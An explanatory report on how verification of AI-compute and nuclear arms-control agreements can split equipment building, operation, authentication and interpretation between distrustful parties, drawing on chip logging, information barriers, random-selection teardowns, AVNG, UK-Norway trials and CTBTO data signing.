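# Splitting verification among parties that distrust each other: who builds, runs and authenticates each layer

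## Why the layers are given to different parties

When rival states agree to limit a weapon or a technology, each usually wants a way to verify that the others comply. Nuclear verification is decades old. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does it as a third party for many states at once, while the United States and the Soviet Union verified each other's compliance directly. Verification of AI agreements is much newer and exists mostly as research papers and prototypes. It usually focuses on data centres full of AI chips, where one state might want to know that another isn't training a model it promised not to train.

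The "host" here is the state or operator whose activity is under scrutiny (AI papers tend to write "Prover"). The "verifier" is the party that checks the host's claims, which could be a rival government or an international agency. Verifiers seldom want to rely on one piece of evidence, because cameras break, inspectors arrive on the wrong day, and chips have flaws. Designers therefore combine several sources of evidence, or layers, and must decide who should build, run and authenticate each one. If a single party controls every layer, it can make them all fail together, and the layers protect hardly better than one would.

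In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. They argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet. They do not ask anyone to slow down now (Fortune, 2026). Amodo, a hardware firm that builds prototypes of such tools and so has a stake in the matter, argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that working verification would let both countries pace AI "without having to naively trust one another". Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes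 the obvious way to evade almost any verification scheme, which is to do the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors.

### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest survey of the possible evidence. It covers only large-scale AI work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and it defines a verification layer strictly, as a set of similar methods that could do the whole job without help from any other layer.

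The verifier has to confirm that the host did the computing work it declared, that this work obeys the rules, that known data centres did nothing undeclared, and that the host has no hidden data centres. Satellite photographs help only to find hidden data centres, and a host can defeat them by building underground, so Baker and colleagues class them as a supplement.

On paper, six kinds of evidence meet the definition. One comes from the AI chips themselves, whose built-in security features could log what the chips compute and sign the record. This gives the closest view of the work, but the verifier has to trust a chip that someone else designed and made. Two more come from devices outside the chips. Network taps copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and analysts check whether that traffic fits the declared work. Analog sensors measure things like power draw and temperature.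 The verifier re-runs random pieces of the declared work on its own chips to check the claimed results, then uses the sensor readings to estimate whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place.

Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, the remaining three layers, all depend on people. A whistleblower reveals a violation on purpose, while an interviewee may reveal one accidentally by contradicting a colleague. Both layers rely on large groups being hard to keep quiet. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. Automation could reduce those numbers and make both layers less useful. Unlike the other two, intelligence work may succeed without the host's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

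Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", and technically they are, since a flaw in a chip's security features does not affect a power meter. But they deliberately leave aside which organisations should do the work, and that choice can also make the layers less independent. The chips, taps and sensors are all in the host's building, and most potential whistleblowers and interviewees live under the host's laws. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists ways a determined state can keep these people from exposing a violation: it can keep the violation away from anyone enrolled in the programme, choose loyal people, or threaten their families. Unless other arrangements are made, the host has some influence over five of the six layers.

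### Forgery and espionage

The verifier fears forged evidence. A host could feed a false signal to a sensor in its basement, and a host with influence over chip manufacture could add a backdoor that makes a forbidden training run look like ordinary work in the logs. Someone inside a data centre can also smuggle results out in the padding bytes of ordinary network packets, or through tiny changes in the packets' timing, while every visible message looks innocent.

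The host fears espionage and sabotage. The most valuable thing in an AI data centre is often a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a rival could copy. Baker and colleagues warn that taps and sensors could have hidden functions for spying or damage. They suggest keeping such devices off the internet, partly so that the verifier can't send one message to many of them at once.

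Both fears appear as design requirements in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a gateway device for all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The host must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in the traffic, and the verifier must not be able to extract the host's proprietary information from the device.

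Even an honest host has reason to resist inspection, which makes resistance hard to interpret. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff. They cite Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he worried that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime.

If the host builds the monitoring device, it knows that the device contains no hidden transmitter, but the verifier can't be sure the readings are real. A verifier that builds the device itself can trust the readings, but then the host has to worry about a hidden transmitter. Nuclear specialists use "certification" for the host's process of satisfying itself that a device is safe and leaks nothing, and "authentication" for the verifier's process of satisfying itself that the device and its data are genuine.

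### Four roles within one layer

If there is a way out, even a partial one, it starts with recognising that "holding" a layer involves four jobs that different parties can do. For a power meter on a data centre cable, one party could design and build the meter, and another could run it on site, keeping it switched on and clamped to the right cable. A third could authenticate the output by checking that the numbers the verifier sees match those the meter recorded. A fourth could interpret the result, deciding whether a jump in power at three in the morning came from a secret training run or ordinary heavy use.

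A dishonest party can do different damage in each of these positions. The maker can build in a backdoor without ever visiting the site. The person running the meter can move it to another cable, however carefully it was made. A biased interpreter can read a violation into genuine data, so the host has good reason to care who gets that job.

Different parties can also do these jobs in practice. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and on most chips that have it, the company that sold the hardware approves the software. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the old cryptographic keys and give that authority to a verifier who doesn't trust the company, without changing who makes or owns the chip. Amodo describes an existing split in which Lucid Computing, a startup, operates racks of AI servers for testing verification tools, while a government-funded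 red team (specialists hired to attack the system) has authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

Cameras are the simplest case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a proposal for international inspectors to install their own cameras in data centres, pointed at the chips, so that nobody can remove or swap hardware unnoticed. The table lists this alongside three other proposals.

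| Arrangement | Who makes the equipment | Who runs it | Who authenticates the output | Who interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging built into AI chips (Baker and colleagues) | Chip company | Host | Verifier, by checking the chip's digital signature | Verifier |
| Gateway on a data centre's outside links (Cankaya and colleagues) | Left open; each processor needs the trust of one side only | Sits at the host's site, under physical monitoring | Both: the verifier receives fingerprints of the data, and the host checks a copy of them | A separate computing cluster that the verifier trusts |
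| "Trusted cluster" for analysing declared data (Baker and colleagues) | Verifier supplies the chips | Verifier, while the host supervises and limits what leaves | Verifier, who physically secures the machines | Verifier, from a very short result such as pass or fail |
| Cameras on AI chips (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) | Inspectors bring their own | Inspectors, in the host's building | Inspectors, who can check on site for tampering | Inspectors |

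Inspectors can do all four jobs in the camera row because a camera aimed at the outside of a server rack captures little sensitive information. Harack and colleagues likewise point out that an inspector who walks past AI hardware learns almost nothing sensitive, unlike one who walks past advanced weapons, for example. But network traffic contains the secrets themselves, so the gateway's designers had to divide the work much more finely.

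### Hashes and digital signatures

Two pieces of cryptography make much of this division possible.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public procedure computes from a file of any size, whether one sentence or a year of network traffic. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to find another file with the same hash.

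In the gateway proposal, this allows the host to keep its data and the verifier to keep only hashes. Suppose that months later the verifier wants to check one Tuesday's traffic. The host delivers the stored data to a secure facility, the facility hashes the data again, and someone compares the new hash with the old one. If they match, this is the traffic that crossed the wire that Tuesday. If the host has edited or lost the record, it can't produce a match. (There is one catch. When the data are easy to guess, such as a yes or a no, the verifier could hash each possible answer and look for the match. The standard remedy is to mix in some random characters first.)

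A hash proves only that data haven't changed since they were hashed. A host that hashes its own logs in private has proved very little, because it could have hashed false records. How much a hash proves depends on who computes it and whether the host could choose what went in.

A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret key. The signer keeps this private key and gives everybody a linked public key. It uses the private key to compute a code from the data. Anyone with the public key can check that the code fits exactly these data, and nobody without the private key can make a code that passes the check. So a sensor in the host's building can sign each reading, and the host can carry the readings to the verifier itself. The host can read them on the way, which eases its fear of spying, but can't alter them without invalidating the signature.

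A sensor's signature authenticates its readings only as long as the private key stays secret. A host that extracts the key from the sensor can sign whatever it likes, and so can a manufacturer that kept a copy. For signing inside AI chips, Baker and colleagues therefore want a key that the host can't read or overwrite without leaving traces. The signature also doesn't help if someone has moved the sensor to a different cable, because it then authenticates readings from the wrong cable.

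### What independence is worth

Suppose that three layers each miss a certain violation 20 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If one cheater can disable all three, the chance is 100 per cent. Harack and colleagues do the same calculation for two mechanisms with miss rates of 20 and 5 per cent and get 1 per cent, also on the condition that the mechanisms' weaknesses are unrelated.

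Most real cases will fall between layers that fail independently and layers that all fail together. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the host has found a single way to disable all three layers, perhaps by bribing a technician who services every device on the site. The overall miss rate is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7 per cent, more than thirteen times the 0.8 per cent rate for independent layers. Adding a fourth layer of the same quality, serviced by the same technician, lowers the rate only to about 10.1 per cent, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the technician.

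The multiplication also assumes that all three layers cover the violation. Taps and power meters in declared data centres cannot detect activity in a hidden one. If only one layer covers hidden sites, the host has a 20 per cent chance of getting away with one, so a sensible cheater will choose that route. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification scheme by its weakest part. Their strict definition of a layer, which requires every layer to cover all four parts of the job, would remove this gap, but the first schemes built will probably have gaps.

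Tampering with a chip design or a sensor requires people, and they can talk, so an attack on a technical layer may be exposed through a human one. In such cases the layers fail together less often than they would if they were independent, and 0.8 per cent is too high.

Giving the layers to different parties is meant to reduce the one-in-ten term. If a chip company holds one layer, a rival state's technicians another and a neutral agency the third, a host that wants nothing reported has to corrupt or deceive all three, unless the holders are already colluding.

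## Who builds the measuring device: host, verifier or both

Building the device is the first of the four jobs in a layer, and nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on it longer than anyone else. In their standard problem, the host declares that a sealed container holds plutonium from a warhead, and the verifier wants to check this before accepting that the warhead is gone.

Taking the measurement is fairly easy. Plutonium isotopes give off gamma rays at different energies, so a good gamma detector can be used to determine the mix, and a neutron counter helps to estimate the mass. Inspectors have long used such instruments on nuclear waste and spent fuel. With a warhead, though, the same readings would reveal much about the weapon. The host doesn't want a rival to have them, and if the verifier is a country without nuclear weapons, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also bars it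 from receiving weapon design information. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), who worked at the US weapons laboratory Los Alamos, see the main difficulty in the requirement that the verifier do its checking "without observing any sensitive information".

Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, traces the difficulty to Field Test 34, a 1960s US study of whether inspectors could tell that material had come from a real warhead. The study team concluded that the verifier would almost certainly have to learn something about the weapon's design, and that the risk of equipment tampering should be taken seriously.

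### A barrier with a light on the outside

The usual answer is an information barrier. The two sides first agree on a few "attributes", which are yes-or-no statements such as "this container holds more than 2 kg of plutonium". The detector and its computer sit inside a shielded enclosure. The computer compares the reading with the agreed threshold, and the only output is a red or green light on the outside that shows the result. Designers build the barrier from several layers of hardware, software and procedure, so that one broken part doesn't release the secret.

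A person can do the barrier's job. In a 2008 US-British exercise, a physicist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did it by hand, according to a joint report by the British government and NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads.

A verifier who sees only a green light cannot tell whether it reflects a real measurement or a hidden switch controlled by the host. MacArthur and colleagues point out that an information barrier that is very good at protecting the host's secrets is also very good at hiding anything that could confirm the declaration, so improving the barrier makes the verifier's problem worse.

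Treaties in force have mostly avoided the problem. New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010, allowed only fairly crude radiation detectors, and inspectors used them only to confirm that an object was *not* radioactive, as Plant notes. This check reveals nothing about a warhead's design, but it also can't confirm that a container holds a warhead, which a treaty on dismantling warheads would require.

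### One test, applied by two sides

In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz reduces the host's certification and the verifier's authentication to the same test, whether the device does everything the parties agreed on and nothing more. The host worries that an extra function could be a hidden transmitter, and the verifier worries that it could be a hidden switch that turns the light green.

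The host and the verifier want mostly the same design. MacArthur and colleagues list fourteen principles, including simplicity, modular parts and full documentation, and ten of the fourteen serve both sides. Two matter mainly to the host: the device should hold no secrets when switched off, and it should release none if it fails. The other two, tamper-evident features and control over who can reach the device, matter more to the verifier because the device will stay in the host's building. Neither side will accept a "black box" from the other, meaning any part or procedure that it can't fully inspect and understand.

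Their standards of proof differ, however, because the host insists on total confidence that nothing leaks, while the verifier has to settle for "appropriate" confidence that the result is true, a phrase that goes back to a 2001 US government task force. MacArthur and colleagues give two reasons why this is less unequal than it sounds. Either side can veto the design, and in most treaties the roles swap, so a host that abuses its position will be the verifier on the next visit. The second reason applies to two nuclear powers that inspect each other, but it gives little reassurance to an international agency, which is never the host.

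### Who gets it last

Whoever builds the device also wants to be the last to examine it in private before it measures anything. MacArthur and colleagues describe two traditional approaches, and in both the builder gets this final private examination.

| Way of building | Who designs and builds | Who has the last private look | What the other side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier-built, as in most IAEA inspections | Verifier, who also authenticates it | Verifier | The host may certify the finished device |
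| Host-built, as in US warhead-measurement prototypes | Host, who also certifies it | Host | The verifier may authenticate it, often under tight constraints |
| Joint development with random selection | Both | Host, for the copy in use; verifier, for copies it takes home | Each side relies on its own look |

Verifier-built equipment suits the IAEA because most of what the agency measures isn't secret, so a host has less to lose from a device it didn't make. For warheads, the host usually builds the equipment. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes one example, a US-built system that American experts showed to a Russian delegation. The Russians picked a sample of plutonium oxide for a second measurement and saw the system shut itself down when someone tried to breach the barrier. They could walk up to the equipment and question the engineers only after the operators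 had shut the system down and secured it. The visit was informative, but it did not amount to authentication.

Brotz proposes calling a device "host-provided" or "verifier-provided" according to which party last had sole control of it, regardless of who made it. If the host buys a commercial detector and has it ready when the inspectors arrive, the detector is host-provided, because the host could have altered it.

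Joint design doesn't settle the matter either, because one side still has the machine last before the measurement. In the slides for their talk, MacArthur and colleagues ask "Who gets it last?" and answer that both sides can't. In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, Luke (2010) assumes that the host will have it last even when both sides developed it, because the equipment must meet the safety, health and security rules of the host's building.

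### Six steps that share the last look

Their way out is to make several copies, so that each side can have the last look at some of them.

1. **Joint design.** Both sides design the device together, cooperate as far as possible on making and testing it, and keep identical reference copies.
2. **Host certification.** The host takes several finished copies and examines each one in private until it is sure that none of them can leak.
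3. **Random choice.** The verifier picks one copy for the measurement and one or more others to take home. Any copies left over go into storage under both sides' seals, as spares.
4. **Teardown.** In its own laboratory, the verifier takes its copies apart. It can do anything it likes to them, starting with the simple question of whether they match the agreed design.
5. **Joint testing.** Both sides test the chosen copy in the host's building.
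6. **Use.** The chosen copy measures the warhead container.

The host is the last party to inspect in private the machine that measures the warhead. The verifier can inspect other copies in private for as long as it wishes, and can take them apart or destroy them. The host cannot tell in advance which copy will be used for the measurement and which the verifier will inspect. The copies taken abroad contain no secret information because they have never been near a warhead.

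This procedure depends on custody of the copies. The host has to guard every copy from certification until use. The verifier has to guard the teardown copies until they reach its home laboratory, and it has to make sure that nobody swaps the chosen copy between the draw and the measurement, even though the host controls the building. If the host can swap the chosen copy overnight, the draw gives the verifier no assurance, which is why the verifier is interested in seals and tamper-evident boxes.

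Joint testing is a limited check because the normal test is hard to carry out here. That test uses a radioactive source that was neither disclosed to the instrument's designer nor programmed into the machine in advance. A realistic source would be several kilograms of plutonium, which belongs to the host and sits in the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to imagine how the verifier could put one in the machine without the host knowing which it was. An electronic pulse generator could imitate the signals and test everything except the detectors. As of 2012, they knew of no comprehensive study of what on-site testing could be allowed.

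They also assume that both sides are committed to the treaty, officially and unofficially. This assumption matters mostly for joint design and joint testing, because a host that signed in bad faith could dispute every component, declare ordinary parts secret or refuse one test after another without doing anything the verifier could point to as cheating. Even under this assumption, the draw and the teardown are useful against a host that cooperates in meetings but rigs its machines.

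### Ten copies and a draw

Suppose there are *n* copies of the device and the host has secretly tampered with *t* of them. The verifier draws one to use and *m* to tear down. Assume for now that a teardown always finds tampering.

The host gets away with it if two things happen. The copy in use must be a tampered one, which has probability *t/n*. Then *n* − 1 copies remain, of which *n* − *t* are clean, and all *m* teardown copies must come from the clean ones. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the whole probability is

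(*t/n*) × C(*n* − *t*, *m*) / C(*n* − 1, *m*).

With ten copies, three torn down and two tampered with, that is 2/10 × 56/84, or about 13 per cent. The other choices open to the host look like this:

| Copies tampered with, of ten | Cheating succeeds unseen | Teardown finds tampering | Nothing happens: clean copy in use, tampering unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
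| 3 | 12.5% | 70.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 83.3% | 7.1% |

A host that cares only about success does best by rigging two copies, but it is then four times as likely to be caught as to succeed. A host that fears exposure would rig one copy or none. A treaty also involves more than one visit, and a host that rigs one copy out of a fresh ten on each of five visits has about a 17 per cent chance of never being caught.

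The verifier can't reduce the 10 per cent in the top row by tearing down more copies. Even if it dismantled all nine machines not in use, a host that had rigged only one machine would still have a one-in-ten chance that the rigged one was in use. The only remedy is to build more copies and tear down more of them. Twenty copies with three torn down leave the host's best chance at about 12 per cent, hardly better than before, while twenty copies with six torn down cut it to about 7 per cent. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection "carried to extremes" becomes cumbersome and expensive, and ten warhead detectors per visit may already be extreme.

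The calculation so far assumes that a teardown always finds tampering. If it finds tampering only half the time, independently for each copy, the host's best choice rises to five rigged machines out of ten, with a success rate of about 23 per cent. Assuming independence favours the verifier. If the host uses the same trick on every rigged machine and the verifier's laboratory uses the same method each time, the laboratory will probably find the trick in all of them or in none.

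### A flaw in every copy

A host that is confident a teardown won't reveal its trick should therefore rig all ten machines. This is its worst plan if the teardown can recognise the flaw, because the first machine dismantled will expose it, but it always succeeds if the teardown can't. Making a hundred copies and dismantling fifty doesn't help the verifier, who would only be comparing fifty flawed machines with each other.

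This could happen even to a device that the verifier helped design, because the two sides agree on a list of requirements and some drawings, while the device itself is a circuit board with software in it. Brotz describes the steps in between. Engineers turn the requirements into a circuit diagram, the diagram into a list of connections, and the list into a physical layout. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into machine code. At each step an inspector can compare the output with the previous one, which has already passed inspection, and check again whether it does what it should and nothing more.

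Some of these comparisons are exact. To check that the software in today's device is the same as last year's approved version, the inspector compares the two bit by bit or compares their hashes, which is highly reliable. But checking whether the approved version was clean takes what Brotz calls a functional comparison. The inspector has to work out whether a block of machine code does only what the source code describes, even though different compilers or compiler settings produce different machine code from the same source. That leaves room for doubt, and many of the tools needed for this comparison don't yet exist.

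Simple hardware is easier to check because an inspector can look at it or X-ray it. Programmable parts, which are common in modern instruments, are harder to check, and AI chips are harder still. Brotz suggests that two organisations could measure how good the inspection tools are by running blind tests on each other, in which one makes altered and unaltered designs and the other tries to tell them apart. This would at least replace guesses about how well teardowns work with measurements.

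Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, prefer to divide the device itself. They identify the modules that matter most to one side or the other and propose a mechanism that lets one party supply such a module and the other trust it, even when it contains programmable parts. They think this may be a major breakthrough. It would extend the division of layers between the parties down to the circuit board, and would leave the connections between modules as the place to attack.

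A bolder idea is to keep secrets out of the machine altogether. In 2017 researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, another US weapons laboratory, announced CONFIDANTE, a way of checking warheads that does this, as R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) reported. Rival methods from Princeton and MIT physically load something that needs protection into the equipment, such as the complement of the image that a true warhead should produce. With CONFIDANTE, the verifier could in principle watch the measurement in person and examine every part of the machine, so it would matter much less who had the last private look at it.

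### AVNG: a Russian machine with American advice

The fullest trial of joint development began under the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked out how the agency could check plutonium from the two countries' weapons programmes. According to Smith's *AVNG*, one product was the measurement system of that name, short for Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays. American and Russian experts wrote the specifications together, and the Russian weapons institute at Sarov built the system under a contract between the two countries' laboratories. The requirements were in print by 2001, and the demonstration took place in June 2009.

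The machine described in *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) had three lights, which showed whether the container held plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as expected of weapon material. In secure mode the operators saw only the lights. In open mode, which worked only for containers with special grooves marking their contents as unclassified, a monitor also showed the detailed readings.

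A machine with a test mode might measure correctly only when it is being tested. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains how the designers addressed this risk with two computers and a one-way link. The control computer registered what kind of container was inside and which mode applied. The measurement computer received none of this information, and the link carried no data towards it, so it had to run the same program every time. The link alone couldn't stop a rigged program from recognising a familiar test source by its radiation.

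For three days, the Russians ran the machine in a secure area while the American observers stayed in a conference room in an open area, with a telephone. Each afternoon the observers watched that morning's video. To check that the video was live and not an earlier recording, they phoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. Each morning they handed over an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and then looked for it on the screen. They also chose which plutonium source came next and asked for a calibration run with an empty container, which failed, as it should have.

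Every assay produced the right pattern of lights. The operators filled in the grooves on one container so that it would count as classified, and the machine measured it correctly in secure mode. When they opened a door, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, the system shut down as designed. The sources had been certified in Russia, and American experts had confirmed the certificates by analysing the acceptance data. Kondratov and colleagues list no assay of the source that would have been hardest to classify, which was on both thresholds at 2 kg and a ratio of 0.10.

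The Americans knew the AVNG's design well and saw it give correct answers on known plutonium. Thron and colleagues claim many layers of added confidence, but not certainty. Random selection applied only to the sources. Nobody picked one AVNG at random from an identical batch and shipped another to America to be taken apart, although the designers had used standard electronic modules partly to make something like this possible. MacArthur and colleagues say the project explored some issues of joint development but was not a true case of it.

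Luke, who reviewed the collaboration from the American side, writes that the experts met twice a year in the early stages and talked by phone every month, but that this wasn't enough. The project took much too long, partly because of budgets, politics and staff turnover. It helped that the problem was narrow and that both sides had accepted the need for a barrier at the outset, so the Russians didn't have to analyze exactly what they were hiding. He concludes that adversaries can design a machine together, but that it takes a great deal of work.

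### The Norwegian and British barriers

Britain and Norway tried a smaller version from 2007, the first time a nuclear and a non-nuclear state had worked together on this. Their report to the NPT's review conference (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes a joint design and two prototypes, one built in each country. The device was cheap, light and battery-powered, with a germanium detector and an electronic unit made from ordinary commercial parts. It showed a green light if it found enough of the declared material and a red one if it didn't, then deleted its data.

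They used a form of random selection on the parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module for another, and could take modules away to check them. After the measurement, every module could still be available for inspection except the one that had processed the secret data, which is the one a cheating host would tamper with.

In June 2009 Britain and Norway tested both prototypes in a mock weapons plant in Norway. To reduce the risk of leaking real secrets, they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear state and Britain the inspector, and the "warhead" contained a cobalt-60 source instead of plutonium. Both prototypes worked. But the host supplied all the equipment used inside the dismantling area, and the players agreed to treat it as authenticated without authenticating it. The inspectors added their own protection to the host's seals by spreading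 on adhesive mixed with a few pennies' worth of glitter. They then photographed the random pattern, which the host would have struggled to reproduce.

The project ended in 2016, when the researchers published the full designs, code and test data. Plant reports that they clearly described it as a research tool, unfit for operational use. In his view, the main problem had always been whether anyone could build equipment that both sides trusted, rather than how to detect the nuclear material.

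A more realistic exercise supported the same conclusion. In November 2011, British and American teams dismantled a mock-up weapon containing real fissile material and simulated explosives at Burghfield, a working British warhead plant. One aim was to authenticate the equipment. By NNSA's account, the exercise drew attention to a conflict "inherent" in keeping both the host's certification and the verifier's authentication intact, even between two allies who are allowed to exchange nuclear secrets.

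### Y-12 and after

The next step was to let the verifier bring the equipment. In June 2022 the Quad, a partnership of Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, ran a data authentication demonstration at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. The United States was the host, and one of the other three countries supplied the device, a wired monitor that works as an electronic seal on a container. The partners studied how the plant's certification procedures affected the inspectors' trust in the hardware, software and data.

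Sandia, the host's own laboratory, had designed the monitor that the verifier delivered. Under Brotz's rule this doesn't matter much, provided the verifier was the last to have the device alone. The certification procedures put that at risk, because if the plant's security staff examine the device out of the verifier's sight, it in effect becomes the host's.

The monitor's electronics provide part of the answer. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) explains that sensors in this family sign each message at the source and number the messages in sequence, so a missing one leaves a gap. The private key sits in an enclosure that destroys the key when it detects tampering. If security staff opened the box, the verifier would therefore stop receiving signed messages but would not receive forged ones. The drawback is that a machine in the host's plant contains a secret key, and the 2012 slides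 by MacArthur and colleagues rule out secret keys for both sides. A host that accepts the monitor has to be satisfied that the key is used only to sign messages. It helps that a seal, unlike a warhead detector, never collects secret information.

In October 2024 DSA, Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority, described a recent exercise at Sandia in which about 40 people from the four Quad countries used a facility no longer in daily use to stand in for a plant that makes and dismantles warheads. Earlier exercises had concentrated on individual inspections, but this one added continuous monitoring to make sure that nobody was secretly producing or maintaining weapons between visits. Monitoring equipment may stay in the host's building for years, in which case the verifier has to worry less about who saw it last before the measurement than about who has been alone with it during that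 time.

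## Stations run by the host, with data authenticated centrally

The largest system in which hosts run monitoring equipment for years belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has 187 signatories, but it isn't in force because all 44 states it names must ratify it first and some haven't. A preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO after the future treaty organisation, runs the verification system provisionally.

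The plan is for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Most stations listen for the waves that an explosion sends through the ground, the sea or the air. Only the radionuclide stations, which collect radioactive particles and gases, can show that an explosion was nuclear. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts the stations that met every technical requirement at the end of 2025 and so had certification as operational:

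| Type of station | What it picks up | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground waves, reported continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground waves, reported when Vienna asks | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
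| Total | | 321 | 293 |

According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*, an infrasound station in Antarctica was certified on 5 October 2026. That brings the number of certified stations to 294, if nothing else has changed. Fourteen of the 16 laboratories are also certified.

### Who does which job

The host usually assigns a national body to run a station. The Hydrographic Department runs the seismic station at Chiang Mai, according to Thailand's Office of Atoms for Peace (2026). The University of Alaska team that designed and installed the Antarctic station operates 21 others around the world.

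Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, the host and the CTBTO's staff, the Technical Secretariat, must cooperate in setting up, operating, financing and maintaining each station. The host must let the Secretariat check the equipment and communication links on site, and must change equipment or procedures to meet agreed requirements, including those on security and authentication. The Secretariat gives the host technical help. Hosts pay the regular running costs of auxiliary seismic stations, including physical security, and some developing countries have struggled to do so.

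Until the treaty enters into force, the protocol isn't binding, so the CTBTO relies heavily on separate agreements with individual hosts. Fifty of the 89 hosts have signed one, and 42 of those agreements are in force.

The host runs the station, and the CTBTO in Vienna authenticates its data. Each member state interprets the data for itself. Coxhead and Jepsen (2009), in *Putting the CTBT into practice*, contrast this with the IAEA, which itself assesses the evidence and reports on compliance. The CTBTO has no mandate to say that anyone has broken the treaty.

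No verifier would let a host run a warhead detector alone for years. Letting a host run a CTBTO station is less risky because each station monitors for explosions worldwide, so stations in other countries also cover Thailand, for example. Seismic readings also reveal little that a host would want to hide. All members may see the readings, so the system needs no information barrier, and CTBTO's designers could concentrate on preventing forgery. The IAEA has a harder task with its remote monitoring devices, whose data must be confidential as well as authentic, as Coram, Hymel and colleagues explain in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*.

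### From the vault to the member states

Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) and CTBTO's *International Data Centre* together describe the path of a seismic reading.

1. A seismometer in a locked vault, cabinet or building turns ground movement into an electrical signal, and a digitiser turns the signal into numbers.
2. A switch registers whether anyone has opened the enclosure. The station puts the state of the switch into the same stream of data as the readings, so Vienna receives both together.
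3. The station's computer divides the stream into blocks called frames. A security token, a small device that holds the station's private key, signs each frame. CTBTO's standard station software handles this step as well as collecting, storing and sending the data, as Miljanovic Tamarit (2019), in *Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, describes.
4. The signed frames travel to Vienna over satellite, mobile, internet or land links, either directly or through the host's own national data centre.
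5. The International Data Centre in Vienna checks each signature against the station's public key. It leaves out frames that fail when it searches for events. It also watches the state of the switch.
6. Software works out which signals at different stations came from the same event, and issues lists one, four and six hours afterwards. Analysts correct the lists and publish a reviewed bulletin within two days.
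7. Member states receive the bulletins and can also have the raw data. Their national centres can check the signatures for themselves.

Vienna checks the data first, but any state with the right software can repeat the check. Neither Vienna nor the host can alter a reading unnoticed.

Radionuclide stations work more slowly and have less to send. Collecting, measuring, sending and processing a sample takes at least two days. Their intrusion switches send a message when their state changes. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999), also from Sandia, showed that such a station could sign its reports with ordinary secure e-mail, since they already travelled by e-mail.

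### Making and replacing the keys

The token generates the key pair internally, so nobody has to carry a private key to the station or keep a copy elsewhere. The public key goes through the Secretariat's secure portal to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate tying that key to that station. Vienna and the national centres can fetch the certificates from a directory. Revocation lists record the dates between which each certificate was valid, so someone can check an old reading against the key in use at the time.

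If the token works as designed, the host has the private key in its building but can't read it, and Vienna has only the public key.

The Secretariat authorises a change of keys by sending the station a signed command, and the station checks the signature before obeying. In the 1999 demonstration, the data centre commanded a radionuclide station to replace its key pair and then fetched the new public key. The station also checks the signature on orders to calibrate an instrument, because an outsider could otherwise order a calibration at a convenient moment and spoil the readings.

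The weakest point is probably the certificate authority. Anyone who could put a false certificate into the directory could sign invented readings in a station's name, and every state that checked them against the directory would accept them. The host might notice, because it would have its own record of what the station sent, but it would then have to persuade everyone else that the readings were false.

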